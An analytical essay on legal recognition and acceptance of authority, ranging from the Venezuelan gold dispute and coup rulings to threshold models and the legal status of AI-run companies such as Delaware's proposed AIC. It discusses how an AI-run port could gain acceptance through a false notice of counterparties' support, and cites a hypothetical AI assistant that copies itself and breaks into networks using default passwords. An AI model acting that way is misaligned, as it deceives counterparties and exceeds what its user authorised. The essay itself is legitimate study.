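Venezuela's central bank keeps about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England. In 2018 it asked to withdraw part of its reserves, and the Bank declined, citing anti-money-laundering requirements, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). Nicolás Maduro had claimed victory that year in a presidential election that the opposition and many foreign governments regarded as rigged. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of the opposition-led National Assembly, declared himself interim president. Britain recognized him on 4 February, and dozens of other countries did so around that time.

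Venezuela then had two presidents and two central bank boards. Maduro's board in Caracas ran the central bank. Guaidó appointed an ad hoc board, which did not run the bank but claimed the right to give instructions about the gold. In May 2020 Maduro's board sued for the gold's release, saying it would spend the proceeds on pandemic relief through the United Nations.

The High Court ruled for Guaidó's side that July, but the Court of Appeal overturned the ruling in October. It thought Britain might have recognized Guaidó as entitled to be president and Maduro as president in fact. Britain had kept its ambassador in Caracas and continued to deal with Maduro's officials, which gave this view some support.

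The Supreme Court disagreed on 20 December 2021. The Foreign Secretary had named Guaidó as interim president, and recognizing one president meant not recognizing the other in any capacity. Under the one voice rule, the judges could not search the embassy's dealings for a different answer. They also declined to question Guaidó's choice of board members, because it was the official act of a recognized head of state. But Venezuela's highest court had annulled the appointments. The Supreme Court sent the question of whether to give effect to those rulings back to the Commercial Court, which refused to do so in July 2022.

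Maduro controlled the army, the ministries and the central bank building, but this did not help his case in the London courts. The courts accepted that the ad hoc board could represent the central bank in its dealings with the Bank of England, but neither side got the gold, which stayed in the Bank of England's vault.

### After Guaidó

Guaidó never governed Venezuela, and on 30 December 2022 his own side, the opposition assembly, voted to abolish the interim presidency. In January 2023 Britain stopped treating him as president but did not recognize Maduro in his place, so the ad hoc board outlasted the presidency that had created it. Maduro's later challenges failed, and IntelliNews reports that the rulings were still in effect in August 2026.

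After US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president with Washington's tacit approval, and the opposition remained out of power. The Bank of England kept the Venezuelan gold it held. Two days after the capture, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament that Britain would continue to withhold recognition and press for a transition to democracy, according to City AM's *Future of Bank of England's Venezuelan gold back in spotlight*.

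Then two earthquakes struck Venezuela on 24 June, killing more than 6,000 people. Mining Weekly's *Venezuela looks to UK-held gold reserves for reconstruction as inflation surges* (2026) reports that prices rose by almost 20% in July alone and that Rodríguez appealed to King Charles for the gold. In August her government and delegates of the National Assembly elected in 2015, the last one to be widely recognized internationally, agreed to recover the gold together and spend it on reconstruction.

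Ramón López, one of the assembly's delegates, said that the money would pass through accounts at the US Treasury, and that international firms would audit the spending on housing, health centres and schools. The Treasury had managed Venezuela's oil revenues in a similar way since Maduro's capture. The agreement covered the gold, by then worth about $4 billion, and $120 million left over from a gold swap with Deutsche Bank that had ended in 2019. It also included a promise to overhaul the judiciary, although López denied that his side was trading the gold for changes to Venezuela's supreme court.

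By September the plan appeared to have changed. The *Financial Times* reported that the two sides were close to moving the gold to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Rodríguez's government would gain legal control of the gold and could borrow against it, but not sell it immediately. The Bank of England replied that it could not act until a British court issued a further order on who had authority over the account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*.

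Britain and Venezuela announced the same month that they would exchange ambassadors again. On 7 December Chris Elmore became the first British minister to visit Caracas in 16 years, according to CR Hoy's *Venezuela y Reino Unido dialogan en Caracas sobre el oro retenido* (2026). After he met the two Venezuelan delegations, a joint statement said the delegations had agreed to recognize the central bank board in Caracas as the "only legitimate authority" over the gold. They had formally notified the British court, according to Europa Press' *Gobierno y oposición pactan que el Banco Central de Venezuela disponga* (2026). The gold was still in London, more than eight years after the dispute began. Its price was about twice the figure a British court used in 2022, according to Martinez's *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London* (2026).

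The 2015 assembly had no army or ministries, but it got a say in how a government that had both would spend $4 billion. It got that say only because its side had won in court. It could not spend the money itself, and it eventually ceded its claim to the people who ran the country.

### What brought exiles home

Recognition preserved assets and legal title for years in these cases, mostly because the assets were in countries that recognized the government. It did not put anyone back in office by itself. Allied armies freed Norway, a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and a West African force restored Sierra Leone's president in 1998. Recognition probably made some of this easier, because a recognized government can lawfully invite foreign soldiers in. But another country still has to be willing to send them, and none was willing to do so for Guaidó.

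Recognition also tends to lapse. Sometimes it ends with a leader's term, as when the United States stopped recognizing Panama's ousted president, Eric Delvalle, on 1 September 1989. More often, outside governments have business with the country and eventually want to deal with someone who is there. Britain recognized Guaidó for just under four years. A few governments continued to recognize Poland's government-in-exile after others had stopped, but they were not the ones with influence over Poland.

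### Directors who cannot direct

The law on exiled governments does not deal with AI, so applying it to a company is an inference. The hypothetical port, where AI systems make every decision and the directors keep their titles, is a reasonable test case. Suppose the directors want to change the order in which ships unload and find that they can't. Staff follow the schedule the systems issue, nobody understands it well enough to write another, and switching the systems off would close the port. The directors still come to work, but they have a formal grant and no effective control, much like a government in exile.

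The directors would personally own little. Guaidó did not own Venezuela's gold, and a company's money belongs to the company, which its shareholders own. But directors have authority to act for the company by giving orders to its bank, signing contracts, going to court, or ending the agreement with whoever supplies the AI systems.

That authority would be most useful where an outsider holds something for the company and releases it only on an authorized signature, as with the bank balance, the insurance policies and the contract to run the port. It would be least useful on the quayside, where the work depends on passwords, schedules and the habits of the staff. Similarly, Guaidó had a claim to gold in London that courts would uphold, but he could not appoint a customs officer in Caracas.

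If the directors wrote to the bank disputing a payment that the systems had ordered, the bank might well do what the Bank of England did and hold the money until a court decided whose instructions it should follow. This would hurt an AI-run port much more than it hurt Maduro, who could still tax people and sell oil. A port that stopped paying its dockers might last a few weeks, while Venezuela managed for eight years without its gold. Some directors would decide not to write to the bank, because holding the money would hurt them too.

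Talmon's tests also make the directors' independence doubtful. The company plainly exists and its shareholders chose the directors, so there is a body to represent and people properly appointed to represent it. But if a nominal human head signs all the important business, year after year, that looks like the systematic and permanent control that makes a government a puppet. Such a director is more like Pétain at Sigmaringen than King Haakon in London. The comparison with exile therefore holds only for directors who object. An exiled government withholds its title from the people who have taken its country, while a director who signs everything gives the AI systems the title they lack.

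Outsiders could in principle defer indefinitely to directors who did object. Company law is closer to Pavlopoulos' rule than to Talmon's, in that a director generally remains one until he resigns, his term ends or the shareholders remove him. In practice, deference would probably weaken for the reasons it weakened with the exiles. Shipping lines need a berth this week, and the systems can provide one while the directors can't. Directors also retire, and their successors may never have run the port without the systems. After a few such changes, the board might no longer know enough to give workable orders, and the bank would have little reason to consult the directors even though it still accepted their signatures.

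The directors have a large advantage over any exiled government because they live in the same country as the port. A local court can order staff and suppliers to obey them, and the police can enforce the order. A board that went to court in the first year would very likely win and get its port back. After ten years it would probably still win, but it might have to close the port to take charge of it.

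## Why does acceptance by some lead others to accept?

People often accept a new authority because they expect other people to accept it. For example, a fuel supplier that delivers on a new manager's order gets paid only if the company's accounts office and bank also treat the manager as entitled to give orders. Two prominent twentieth-century legal philosophers thought that law depends on this kind of acceptance, and judges have had to apply the idea after coups.

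### Hart and Kelsen on what makes law valid

Officials need a test to tell the law from other rules, which H. L. A. Hart called the rule of recognition in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In Britain the rule is, roughly, that whatever the monarch and Parliament enact together is law. A speed limit is valid because it passes this test, but no further law makes the test itself valid. The test exists because judges, ministers and police officers use it and criticize colleagues who don't. If most of them switched to a different test, the foundation of the legal system would change even if Parliament had passed no act.

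No official can keep a rule of recognition going alone. A judge who applies the old constitution after everyone else has dropped it writes judgments that nobody enforces, so each official has a reason to watch which rule the others follow.

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his account, every legal rule takes its validity from a higher one. A parking fine depends on a by-law, the by-law on a statute, and the statute on the constitution. The chain has to end somewhere, and Kelsen ended it with a basic norm, or *Grundnorm*, which is the assumption that people ought to follow the constitution. He added that a legal order is valid only if it is by and large effective, meaning that people mostly obey it and officials mostly apply it.

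After a successful revolution, the basic norm can change and a new legal order begins. *An Analysis of the Supreme Court of Pakistans Application of Kelsens Grundnorm* (Rasool, 2019) points out that Kelsen's theory offers no way to judge the means that brought the new order about, because he kept law strictly apart from morality. Some judges took him to be advising them to approve coups, though he was only describing what lawyers assume when they call an order valid.

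### What judges did after seizures of power

On 7 October 1958 President Iskander Mirza annulled Pakistan's constitution and imposed martial law. The Supreme Court was then hearing the case of Dosso, a man from Baluchistan whom a council of tribal elders had convicted of murder, and had to decide whether the constitution still protected him. Following Kelsen, Chief Justice Muhammad Munir held that an abrupt political change outside the constitution's terms is a revolution, and that the test of whether it has annulled the constitution is "the efficacy of the change". Mirza's change had been effective, so Munir concluded that the old constitution was no longer in force.

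The Lex's *The State Vs Dosso & another* dates the ruling to 27 October, twenty days after the proclamation. General Ayub Khan forced Mirza out of office that night. Martial law continued under Ayub, but twenty days was evidently too short to tell who would be running the country.

*Miss Asma Jilani Versus The Government of the Punjab and Another* (1972), a challenge to detentions under martial law, led the court to overrule its own decision in *Dosso* and call General Yahya Khan, who had taken power in 1969, a usurper. Yahya had resigned four months earlier, after losing a war, so the judges could say this fairly safely. The ruling did not stop the same court from upholding General Musharraf's 1999 coup in 2000, on grounds of necessity. A new chief justice presided, because his predecessor had refused to swear an oath under the military's rules. Hart's account makes sense of that oath, since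 a government can change what officials accept by replacing the officials.

Judges have refused to recognize a new government while their refusal could still affect the outcome. In 2001 Fiji's Court of Appeal ruled that the 1997 constitution remained in force despite the previous year's coup. The interim government accepted the decision and held elections within months.

In Rhodesia, the courts had to rule while the ousted government was still trying to return. Ian Smith's white-minority government declared the colony independent of Britain on 11 November 1965. Days earlier, its minister of justice had lawfully detained Daniel Madzimbamuto under emergency powers that expired the following February. Smith's government then kept him in prison under its own regulations, and his wife sued. Rhodesia's appeal court held that a government in control could lawfully do whatever its predecessor could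 have done.

She took the case, *Madzimbamuto v Lardner-Burke*, to the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from British colonies. Lord Reid and the majority accepted that many lawful governments began as coups. They did not disagree with the result in *Dosso*, or with a similar ruling from Uganda, whose chief justice had found the new government "well established" and without a rival. But Britain was still trying to regain Rhodesia, and nobody could be certain that it would fail. If Smith's government were already lawful, Britain would be opposing a lawful ruler just by asserting its own rights. The majority therefore held that Smith's government was not lawful and that the detention was invalid.

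Lord Pearce dissented. He would have upheld acts needed for the ordinary running of the country, provided they did not impair citizens' lawful rights or help the usurpation, and he thought this detention qualified.

The ruling had little effect in Rhodesia. According to a note in the law report, the country's judges then feared that resigning would cause chaos, and they concluded that they could keep sitting only by treating Smith's government as fully lawful. Acceptance had spread among officials inside the country, but no foreign state ever formally recognized the government.

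All these judges were assessing something that their own decisions affected. When a court rules that a new government is effective, it makes that government more effective, because police officers and banks take note of the ruling.

### A bet on what others will do

A bank or supplier that deals with a doubtful authority faces much the same choice as the judges, and a little arithmetic makes it easier to follow. Suppose that accepting the authority gains a party an amount *b* if acceptance becomes general, and costs it an amount *c* if the authority fails. Refusing gains and costs nothing. (If refusing a body that everyone else accepts would lose the party some business, that loss belongs in *b*.) If the party thinks the chance of general acceptance is *p*, its expected gain from accepting is

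*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*).

Suppose the company at the hypothetical port announces that its AI systems will now issue instructions without a director's signature. A tug operator would earn £30,000 from a week's work on those instructions, but would lose £10,000 in fuel and wages if a court later declared them void. It should accept if it thinks the chance of general acceptance is above 10/40, or 25%. The bank would earn only £2,000 in fees and might have to reimburse a payment of £98,000, so it needs to be more than 98% sure of general acceptance.

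Gatekeepers such as banks are cautious mainly because their *c* is so large compared with their *b*. A law that limits their losses can quickly make them less cautious. If the bank could lose no more than £2,000, it would need only better-than-even odds to accept. A 1941 American statute limits losses in this way by protecting banks that follow the State Department's instructions.

The chance *p* depends on what the other parties decide, and they are making the same calculation. If they all expect acceptance, they all accept and turn out to be right. The same is true of refusal, so the same gains and losses can lead to either outcome.

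### Ten counterparties

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, offers an explanation of how a group gets from general refusal to general acceptance. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

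Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. He then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2, so that the first person breaks a window and nobody follows.

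Applying Granovetter's model to the port is an inference, because he was not writing about companies. Suppose ten counterparties are deciding whether to act on the unsigned instructions, and each judges the chance of general acceptance by the share of the other nine that have already accepted. The tug operator, with its 25% threshold, then accepts once three others have, and the bank, with its 98% threshold, accepts only once all nine have. The remaining thresholds are invented.

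| Counterparty | Threshold | Threshold after one change |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel supplier | 1 | **2** |
| Haulage firm | 2 | 2 |
| Tug operator | 3 | 3 |
| Small shipping line | 4 | 4 |
| Crane repair firm | 5 | 5 |
| Large shipping line | 6 | 6 |
| Insurer | 7 | 7 |
| Customs office | 8 | 8 |
| Bank | 9 | 9 |
| **Number that accept** | **10** | **1** |

With the original thresholds, the software supplier accepts at once because it sells the systems. The fuel supplier follows, then the haulage firm, and after ten rounds the bank accepts too. If the fuel supplier waits for two others to accept instead of one, only the software supplier accepts, even though the average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

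Granovetter wrote the process as an equation, *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]. Here *r*(*t*) is the proportion that has joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the proportion whose threshold is *x* or less. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone who hasn't joined has a threshold above *r*.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for everyone to join. At every level of participation *L*, from zero to one short of the whole group, more than *L* members must have thresholds of *L* or less. If the fuel supplier's threshold is two, the condition fails at *L* = 1, because only the software supplier has a threshold of one or less. If the fuel supplier keeps its original threshold but the insurer waits for eight others instead of seven, the condition fails at *L* = 7. Seven counterparties then accept, but the insurer, the customs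 office and the bank never do.

This makes it risky to infer people's opinions from the outcome. If ten counterparties would each follow a single other firm but none is willing to go first, all ten will wait forever. Granovetter also modelled a crowd of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds lay close together, at most about six people rioted. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12, nearly everyone did, because a wider spread gives more people the low thresholds needed to start the process.

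### The first few to accept

The software supplier would accept the port's AI systems regardless of what others did, so the fuel supplier's decision determines whether they gain acceptance at the port. The fuel supplier is a small firm that no one would think of as a gatekeeper. Someone who wanted the systems to gain acceptance could offer it a discount, and someone who wanted to prevent that could persuade it to wait until one more firm had accepted them. Either would probably be much easier than persuading the bank.

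In practice, some acceptances count for more than others. Granovetter gives the example of a man who will join a riot once he perceives that 50% of the crowd has joined. In a crowd of 100, 48 people are rioting, including 15 of the 20 he knows. If he gives friends twice the weight of strangers, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins in. A bank deciding whether to accept an AI-controlled organization would presumably give extra weight to acceptance by other banks and its regulator, and little to acceptance by a haulage firm.

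Whether acceptance spreads also depends on luck. Granovetter imagined a city whose residents' thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99%, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. In 51% of such crowds, either nobody riots or one person does, because the crowd has no one with a threshold of 0% or no one with a threshold of 1%. Two ports with the same kinds of customers could likewise end up with one widely accepted and the other not.

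Macy and Evtushenko found that a stalled process can restart by chance. In Granovetter's model, people act exactly when the count reaches their threshold. Macy and Evtushenko instead gave each simulated person a probability of acting that rises smoothly as the count approaches and passes the threshold. At the lower of the two noise levels they mainly used, people departed from Granovetter's strict rule about 3% of the time. This was enough to carry groups past small gaps between thresholds, and even to start a cascade in groups with too few people willing to go first. The effect grew with the size of the group. At the port, if one firm's caution has stalled acceptance, a clerk at the fuel supplier who processes an unsigned order by mistake could set the whole sequence going.

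### Coups as coordination

Coups are better evidence than imaginary crowds, since officers have to choose a side within hours and a wrong choice can get them killed. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) studies 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000, about half of which succeeded, and draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants. It also examines seven attempts in Ghana and the failed Soviet coup of 1991 in detail.

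Singh treats coups as coordination games, in which each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Other writers had treated them as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, which the more popular side wins. According to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They backed the side that seemed more likely to win, partly to protect their soldiers. This would also explain why most coups involve little bloodshed.

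Singh found that higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) uses a newer dataset of 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. It groups plotters by whether they belonged to the political elite, which overlaps with rank but is not the same. Military leaders inside the elite succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, and officers outside it in 29%.

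Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, objects that senior officers may simply have more force at their disposal. But the colonels and majors in Singh's middle group command the fighting units. If force decided coups, they should do at least as well as generals at headquarters. A general's advantage is his connections, and his claim that the army has changed sides is easier to believe.

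Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters act as soon as their chances of success justify the risk of hanging. If so, the overall success rate of about one-half reflects how much risk plotters will accept, and we can learn little from it about the governments they attack. We also can't infer from these figures how a general who timed his coup less carefully would fare.

Coup plotters usually try to seize the main radio station early. Singh argues that they should spend little of the broadcast justifying themselves and should announce that they have already won and that the rest of the army is with them. He calls this "making a fact" and draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. An officer who hears a broadcast learns what it says, as he would from a private letter, but he also learns that every other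 officer has probably heard it and is thinking about how to respond.

A false announcement can therefore become true because firms believe it. In the stalled version of the port example, suppose all the counterparties read a convincing notice that two firms already act on the AI systems' instructions, when only the software supplier does. The fuel supplier and the haulage firm are each waiting for two firms to accept, so both now accept, and the rest follow one by one. A company could do this with a notice to customers that has a few names on it, and would not need a radio station.

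During the 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment. The coup soon collapsed.

Coup plotters who seize the broadcasters can still fail. Turkish plotters took over state television in 2016 and announced that they were in charge, but President Erdoğan answered them through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded their tanks. Orbach concludes that a single broadcast has much less effect in a country with many channels. He also thinks Singh underrates ideology. The officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them, but few believed it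 once they knew Hitler was alive.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* raises a difficulty with one of Singh's cases. Singh credits the near-success of a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana to the plotters' control of information, but the attempt ended when middle-ranking officers loyal to the government arrested them. Those officers seem to have acted more from loyalty than from a guess about who would win. Singh's theory probably works best where officers have no strong reason to prefer either side, and most of a port's suppliers would be in that position.

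### Where the models stop being useful

Nobody can directly observe a bank's threshold. Granovetter admitted that thresholds are hard to measure before people act and that they change from one situation to the next. Researchers can infer them afterwards from the order in which people joined, but this only restates what happened.

In one early test, David Dozier used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He estimated how thresholds depended on the women's characteristics in 18 of the villages, then predicted the outcome in the other five. Where those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted far better than standard methods. Where they explained less, it did worse. Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the women had made their choices, which makes the good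 results less impressive.

People may also not know how many others have joined. Women in the villages might hide that they used birth control, and counterparties have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their dealings private. Several firms at the port could then be willing to accept if enough others did, and not realize that enough already have.

A single early recognition often prompts no others, as happened when Israel recognized Somaliland. In the simple model, this happens when no other state has a threshold of one. But the model also assumes that each acceptance makes the next more likely, which may not be true when the first party to accept is unpopular. At the port, acceptance by a firm with a bad reputation could make the bank less willing to accept.

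Granovetter noted that his model is of little interest when most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because people are then not reacting to one another. An AI-run port whose directors keep signing documents might well be such a case. Most counterparties would have thresholds of zero, meaning they would deal with the port whether or not others did, so there would be no cascade to notice or interrupt.

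## What legal standing can an AI-run organization get now?

Suppliers and banks can deal with the hypothetical port because the company that runs it has legal personality, meaning it can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A company gets legal personality when someone files the right papers with a registry. No American state gives it to an AI system, so the port's systems make decisions for the company but are not legal persons themselves.

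An AI can run a company under existing law, as long as people fill the posts that the law reserves for them. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a small San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent named Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. Several lawyers and at least two governments have since considered how many of the remaining people a company could do without.

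### Contracts that no person has read

American law already accepts contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract just because electronic agents took part, as long as their actions are legally attributable to whoever would be bound.

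That proviso keeps the software from becoming a party. Despite its name, the law treats an electronic agent more like a tool than like an agent such as an employee or a broker. If the port's AI systems order fuel from a supplier's computer, the port company owes the money.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to adopt, took a similar position in its Model Law on Automated Contracting of July 2024. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed it. The parties can agree in advance to whom an automated system's output will be attributed. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. If the port's systems ordered a thousand times the usual amount of fuel, the supplier could not hold the port to the order if the port could not reasonably have expected it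 and the supplier knew or should have known that. The model law has legal force only in countries that enact it.

A company's knowledge and intent are harder to establish when only its software was involved. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at Quoine's exchange. Quoine reversed the trades, which had favored B2C2, and argued that a mistake had made them void. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known, found that he had not known of any mistake, and held Quoine liable. This test works for a program that only follows fixed instructions, but an AI agent may devise its own trading strategy, and what its programmer knew or intended would then reveal little about the trade.

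### The company with no members

Electronic contracting law lets software bind a company that people own. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in articles of 2014 and 2015 that the owners could leave. He relied on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of American company whose owners are called members and whose operating agreement sets out how it makes decisions. His method has four steps:

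1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers to the company the software and anything it needs to run.
4. The person withdraws, leaving a company with no members.

The company would still be a legal person. It could own the computers its software runs on, and under the operating agreement no human could overrule the software.

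The fourth step depends on the uniform LLC statute, which a number of states have adopted. By default, a company dissolves under the statute after 90 consecutive days without a member. This rule is not among those the statute says an operating agreement cannot change, so Bayern inferred that an agreement could let the company continue indefinitely without members.

Other lawyers doubt that a court would accept this. Matthew Scherer, who has written on the legal status of autonomous systems, rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes. The 90-day period seems meant for finding a new member after the last one dies, and it would be odd if legislators had intended it to create companies with no owners. An operating agreement is also an agreement among members, so it is unclear who could enforce or amend it once they are all gone. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, however, thought such companies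 were possible and found the prospect alarming. No court is known to have upheld one.

The argument still has some influence. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, recall that Nay argued in *Science* in 2023 that the laws of several states do not clearly rule out a company run by an AI agent without any people in charge. This is a weaker claim than that the law allows such a company. If a judge might rule that the company does not legally exist, it would have trouble borrowing money, because the lender could not be sure that there was anyone to repay the loan.

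### Manfred

In 2026 the maker of an AI agent called Manfred said the agent had formed its own company. This is less legally novel than it sounds, because software has filled in formation papers for years and registries mostly check that the filing is complete and the fee is paid. Completing the form would show what Manfred can do, but would not make it the company's owner or director.

People are harder to avoid in the steps around the filing. The US Internal Revenue Service requires an applicant for a company tax number to name a "responsible party", who must be a human being unless the applicant is a government body. Delaware also requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. If Manfred's company has an American tax number, someone has told the government that he or she controls the company. Manfred's maker also had to build the agent and presumably provided the money for the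 fees.

The case is closer to Andon Market than to Bayern's company, because a person remains legally attached to the business, however little that person does.

### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, March 2026) proposes keeping human owners and letting AI systems manage. It begins with a hypothetical liability problem set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult programs from several other companies. Three months later two FBI agents arrive, because one of the programs has used default passwords to get onto other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. By then some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one authorized the connection or how many separate AI agents were involved.

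The law would need two kinds of identification to deal with this. "Thin" identity connects each action by an AI system to a human who may be held responsible for it. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another, where an agent is a program or group of programs that pursues a stable set of goals.

Thin identity would be enough if people could control everything their AI agents did. Arbel and colleagues expect that people often won't have that control, and conclude that the law will have to penalize the agents directly, for example by taking money they need. The penalty has to fall on the right agent. They compare the problem to a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, in which Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never improve Betty's behaviour. But if each twin cares as much about the other's success as her own, a court has to punish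 both, or one will confess for the other.

One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which would hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An ordinary company shows that an act is its own by identifying the officer who did it, but this doesn't work if the officer is an AI that can be copied. An A-corp would use a secure digital certificate. Its human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other AI agents. At a port company, for example, an agent might get permission to book tugs but not to sell a crane. An act not authorized through the certificate would not legally be the company's.

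The certificate provides thin identity because it leads to the company, which would by law have identifiable human owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge over time. AI agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that shared control with an agent pursuing different goals would risk losing these resources, so managers would have a reason to share control only with agents whose goals matched their own. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. Each surviving A-corp would pursue a coherent set of goals and avoid breaking the law where fines would interfere with those goals.

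The thin half of this is convincing because it combines a company register with a digital signature, both of which already exist. The thick half is a prediction about competition, which may work slowly, since ordinary companies can survive for decades with managers who work against each other. The prediction also assumes that AI agents cannot easily get resources elsewhere, but an agent with access to its user's bank account would not need an A-corp. The article itself concludes that voluntary adoption would not be enough and considers legal mandates.

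A certificate would also change how outsiders know who can act for a company. The Bank of England spent years unable to tell which of two boards could give orders about Venezuela's gold. A bank dealing with an A-corp would only have to check the certificate. But it would also obey a thief who had stolen the certificate, or an AI manager the owner had tried to dismiss, unless the owner could cancel it in time.

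### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware has gone further than any other American state towards legally recognizing AI-run companies. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Several other states have recognized businesses governed through blockchain software, but Quinn notes that Delaware's proposal is unusual because it would specifically allow AI agents to be managers.

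*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, a Delaware General Assembly draft dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would be owned by a single member and have an AI agent as its legal manager. AICs could exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some of its rules.

**Admission.** The applicant must be an organization formed in Delaware, so an individual would have to set up a company first. It must describe what it wants to test, the risks to the public and to counterparties, and how it would wind the test down. It must also swear that it can shut off the AI agent. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would normally decide within 30 days, and a rejected applicant could not appeal. Applicants can ask for exemptions from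 particular state rules, but the agency that enforces a rule can veto the exemption. Criminal and consumer protection law would apply in full.

**Records.** The AI manager must document every action it takes in a signed record, and an electronic signature is enough. The company that owns the AIC must keep the test's business records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. State officials could inspect these records, but the public could not obtain them under the state's freedom of information law.

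The draft also addresses the problem in the Singapore case. A court would presume that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its training and abilities. It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. A counterparty could then sue for fraud, for example, without finding a programmer who meant to deceive anyone.

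**Capital.** An AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and must hold a minimum amount of capital, which the secretary of state would set. If the minimum were $100,000, an AIC with liabilities of $400,000 would need total assets of more than $500,000, including at least $100,000 in cash or something close to it. The member must put in enough money at the start and add more when the company falls short, and creditors can enforce this duty.

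The member is otherwise not liable for the AIC's debts, except in cases such as fraud or knowingly letting it do business outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, that this limited liability is the incentive to take part. The duty to add capital might weaken that protection considerably because, read literally, it could let the creditors of a failing AIC demand that the member add money until the company's assets exceeded its debts again.

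**Disclosure.** Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose

- the member's name and contact details,
- its registration number,
- that the state has authorized the test, and that liability protections apply,
- that Delaware does not endorse what it is testing,
- when the test will end, and that it may end sooner,
- where to complain, and
- that Delaware's Court of Chancery will hear any dispute.

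The list does not include a plain statement that an AI agent runs the company, but the company's name must include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation of it. The draft allows tests only with counterparties, which it defines as entities, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, this would stop an AIC from selling to ordinary consumers. That may be a drafting error, since other parts of the draft provide for consumer complaints.

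**Suspension.** The secretary of state, or an official acting for the secretary, could suspend the test or order the AIC dissolved immediately. Either would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the participant had broken the law, gone beyond the approved test, or done something "harmful to the interests of this State or its residents". The participant could appeal to the committee but could not seek review in court under the state's administrative procedures law.

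Banking is the only business excluded by name. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", then added that he did not believe a company would do this in practice. The committee could refuse such an application, so the practical limits would depend on its members.

Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the whole act would lapse 36 months after becoming law unless legislators extended it. These limits might allow a trial at a port, but they would make it very hard for the port to sign a thirty-year lease.

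The member would have much more power than the phrase "AI-run company" suggests, because it could retrain the AI agent or dissolve the company. If the AIC lost its manager, the member would have to appoint another AI agent within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue at the agent's direction, but under the draft only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights.

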